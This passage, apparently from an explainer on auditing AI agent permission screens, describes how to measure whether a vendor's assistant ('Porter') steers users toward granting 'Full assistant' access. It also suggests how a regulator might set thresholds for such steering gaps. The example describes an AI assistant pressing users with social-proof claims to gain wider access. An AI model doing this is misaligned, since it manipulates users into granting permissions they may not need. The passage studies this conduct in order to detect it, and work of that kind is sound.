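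The rate may also be high because the vendor has started steering users in a place the list doesn't cover. Suppose the gap on the permission screen itself is one point, but Porter tells people in chat beforehand that everyone chooses "Full assistant". Both groups in a test of the screen have heard this, so the comparison can't detect its effect. The auditor has to compare whole set-ups, giving one group a short factual explanation in place of the vendor's messages. If the gap then grows to 12 points, the messages account for most of it.

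The auditor still has to judge whether the messages are honest, because ordinary persuasion can also raise the grant rate. The auditor should check whether they are true and whether they mention any narrower permission that would do the job, then include the honest ones in both versions and measure the grant rate again.

For permissions that cover money, messages or deletion, a regulator could, for example, require vendors to explain or correct any steering gap above five points. It shouldn't cap the grant rate itself. A vendor with a useful and well-explained agent would exceed the cap, and could most easily get back under it by making "yes" harder to find.
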